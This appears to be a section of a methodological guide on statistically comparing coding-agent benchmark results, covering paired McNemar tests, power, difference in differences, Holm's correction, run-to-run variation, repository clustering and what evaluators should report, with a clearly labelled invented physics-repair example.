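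Comparing the two pass rates as if they came from different sets of tasks wastes information, because a task that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that each score about 50% and disagree on 10% of the tasks. Ignoring the fact that both models attempted the same tasks would overstate the uncertainty in the difference by a factor of about 2.2.

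### How small an effect a study can detect

A p of 0.50 does not show that the information had no effect. If b tasks pass only in the first version and c only in the second, out of N, the pass rate changes by (c − b)/N, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of each difference. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it runs from a 14-point loss to a 5-point gain, and for DeepSeek-V4-flash, from a 1-point loss to a 14-point gain. Both intervals include effects large enough to matter.

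Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the 0.05 level, the number of tasks needed is roughly

N = 7.85 f / d²

where f is the share of tasks whose result changes and d is the true difference in pass rates. GPT-5.6 Sol's results changed on 22% of the tasks, so a study with 91 tasks could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points. Detecting a true difference of 4.4 points, the size Xu and colleagues observed, would take about 890 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reaches a similar figure in a worked example, where detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

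Tasks that an agent passes in both versions, or fails in both, do not affect the McNemar test. DeepSeek-V4-flash failed 67 of the 91 tasks in both versions, so most of the benchmark was too hard to show whether the extra information helped. This problem is called a floor effect. The opposite is a ceiling effect, where an agent already passes everything and extra information cannot raise its score.

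Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out tasks whose results are unlikely to change, which saves money without reducing statistical power. The evaluator has to use earlier runs to decide which tasks to leave out, but should not keep only the tasks the agent passed. If an agent has a 60% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, it will pass about 60. If it attempts those 60 again with nothing altered, it will pass only about 36. An evaluator who had renamed the variables between the two runs could mistake this drop for an effect of the renaming.

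### Comparing one drop with another

A significant drop in one condition and a non-significant drop in another do not prove that the conditions differ. Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, describes two effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

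The evaluator therefore has to test the difference between the two changes, known as a difference in differences. Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker agents may benefit more from scientific information. DeepSeek-V4-flash gained 6.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4.4, a difference of 11.0 points. If the two agents' results are treated as independent, the standard error is 6.2 points and the p-value is about 0.07. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that the information affected the two agents differently.

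SchrodingerRepo's control needs the same calculation. The disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate from 46.8% to 35.6% on the 500 old tasks, but the model passed 19 of the 110 new tasks with or without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise does not make the tasks harder.

But if the model lost the same proportion of passes as on the old tasks, 24%, it would lose only four or five of those 19. Even if it lost five and gained none, p would be 0.06, so the control could easily miss an effect of this size. If 10% of results changed, the control would need about 460 new tasks to reach 80% power.

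The control still rules something out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score:

√(p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the pass rate. By this rule, the standard error is 2.2 points for the old tasks and 3.6 for the new ones. The 95% interval for the new tasks extends about 7 points, or eight tasks, either side of zero. A loss of 11.2 points, or 12 tasks, would be outside that range, while a loss of four or five would be well inside it.

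The difference in differences is 11.2 points, with an interval from about 3 to 20. This is good evidence that the disguise does not lower scores on new tasks by the same number of points, but it doesn't rule out the same proportional drop. These intervals are approximate. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because Chen and colleagues averaged three disguised versions of each task, but calculating it requires task-level results.

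### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent attempts 100 repair tasks on physics programs, each in its original form, with surface changes and with physics changes. Experts who know both the science and programming attempt the original and physics-changed versions. No expert sees both versions of the same task, because they would remember the first.

| Solver and change | Passes before | Passes after | Lost | Gained | p |
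|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, surface changes | 70 | 66 | 9 | 5 | 0.42 |
| Agent, physics changes | 70 | 48 | 27 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| Experts, physics changes | 80 | 74 | 12 | 6 | 0.24 |

The surface changes give no clear evidence that the agent relied on recall. But the interval runs from an 11-point loss to a 3-point gain, so the result doesn't show that renaming is harmless. To show that, the evaluator would have to decide in advance how large a change is negligible, and the whole interval would have to fall within that limit. With a limit of 5 points, the invented result would fail this test because the interval includes larger losses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits fixed in advance.

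The agent's score fell 22 points after the physics changes, with an interval from 12 to 32, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator should also compare the two altered versions directly. If the agent passes only the surface-changed version of 24 tasks and only the physics-changed version of 6, the p-value is about 0.001, so the physics changes lowered the score more than the surface changes did.

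The experts lost 6 points on the same physics changes. If the added difficulty affects the agent equally, it explains 6 of the 22 points the agent lost and leaves 16 unexplained. The standard errors are 5.2 points for the agent's drop and 4.2 for the experts', which combine to 6.7. The 95% interval for the 16 points runs from about 3 to 29, and the p-value is about 0.02. The agent's drop is also larger in proportional terms, since it lost 31% of its passes and the experts lost 7.5% of theirs.

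This result supports the claim that the agent depends more than the experts do on the physics taking its usual form, but it does not show why. The agent may have overlooked the instruction that changed the physics, or it may be worse than the experts at long derivations. The wrong answers can help distinguish between explanations. If the agent understood the new rule but still gave exactly the familiar formula's answer on 20 of the 27 lost tasks, template matching would be the best explanation for those 20.

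The 16-point difference does not measure how many of the original 70 passes came from templates, either. An agent might use a template when it works and derive the answer when it doesn't, in which case the physics changes would not lower its score. The 43 tasks that the agent passed both before and after the physics changes are also ambiguous, because some of the altered problems may have templates of their own.

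The example involves five tests, counting the direct comparison and the difference in differences, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Holm's correction therefore sets stricter limits for smaller values of p. It compares the smallest with 0.05/5 (0.010), the next with 0.05/4 (0.0125), the third with 0.05/3 (0.0167), and so on, stopping at the first value that exceeds its limit. The two smallest values here are well below their limits, but the difference in differences has the third smallest, 0.0168 before rounding, which is slightly above its limit.

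The evaluator could avoid that outcome by naming the difference in differences as the main test in advance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies Holm's correction twice, once across all 40 of its tests and once across the 28 it had planned in writing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison it runs, including those the user might not have reported.

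### Repeated attempts

A model's results can change when the same task is repeated. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 received the same 18 flawed problems twice. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18.

Coding agents' scores also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent, based on the model Devstral-2, solved 76.2% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% in all five, so 27% of the tasks had mixed results.

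Small differences early in a run can lead to opposite outcomes. In one Django task, two runs of the same agent produced identical text for the first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Both runs used a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness from a model's output. In practice, some randomness remains, and the setting can change the agent's ability. One model's average fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

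Averaging several attempts at each problem makes smaller differences detectable. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a paired comparison with one attempt per problem needs a difference of about 8 points to reach significance. Averaging enough attempts to remove most of the variation between answers to the same problem would lower that to 2 to 4 points.

Five attempts at each of 100 tasks do not amount to 500 independent tasks, so the evaluator should average the agent's results on each task in each version and analyze the 100 differences between versions. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, instead reduces three attempts to a majority vote and applies the McNemar test. This is simple but loses information, because a task that goes from three passes to two counts as unchanged.

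Running more attempts also cannot make up for having too few tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent at a typical level of variation. That figure accounts only for randomness between runs on the same tasks, so a different selection of tasks could still give a different answer.

### Tasks from the same repository

The McNemar test also assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks from one repository share code, documentation and conventions. An agent that misunderstands one of these may fail several tasks for the same reason. Most repositories in SWE-bench Science contribute only one task, but seven tasks come from a single program for plasma physics.

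Suppose that 15 of the 27 lost tasks in the invented example come from one fluid solver, and none of the gained tasks do. Without that solver, the agent loses 12 tasks and gains 5, and p rises from 0.0001 to 0.14, so the evidence would mostly be about that one program.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats each repository as a group. Miller found that on one reading benchmark, with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. For groups of m tasks whose results have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of about

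1 + (m − 1)r

*AInsteinBench* has an average of about 41 tasks in each of its six codebases. If results on tasks from the same codebase had a correlation of only 0.1, the variance would be five times what it would be if they were independent, and the whole benchmark would be about as informative as 49 independent tasks. Six codebases are also too few to estimate a clustered standard error reliably, so it would be safer to report each codebase separately and limit the claim to those six.

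Several altered versions of one task also form a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. An evaluator with five renamed versions of each solver can do the same.

### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat these calculations from the published results. A report should therefore include:

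- **The paired counts.** For each comparison, state how many tasks the agent passed in both versions, only the first, only the second, and neither. Publish the result of every attempt on every task if possible.
- **The size of each difference and its interval.** Give the differences in points and as a share of the original passes, especially when the starting rates are far apart.
- **The smallest effect the study could reliably detect.** Anyone claiming that a change had no effect should also state the limit they set in advance.
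- **The variation between identical runs.** State the number of attempts, how the analysis combined them, the temperature, and any limits on time or actions.
- **The grouping of tasks.** List the number of tasks from each repository and check whether the result survives without the largest one.
- **Every test.** Separate the planned comparisons from those added later, and explain the correction for multiple tests.
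- **The human comparison.** Report who the experts were, how many attempted each version, and their own lost and gained tasks.
- **The wrong answers.** For physics changes, count how many failures match the familiar formula's prediction and how many show that the agent missed the new rule.
- **Exclusions.** List the tasks removed after an audit and the runs that crashed or timed out, and say whether the evaluator made those decisions before seeing the scores.
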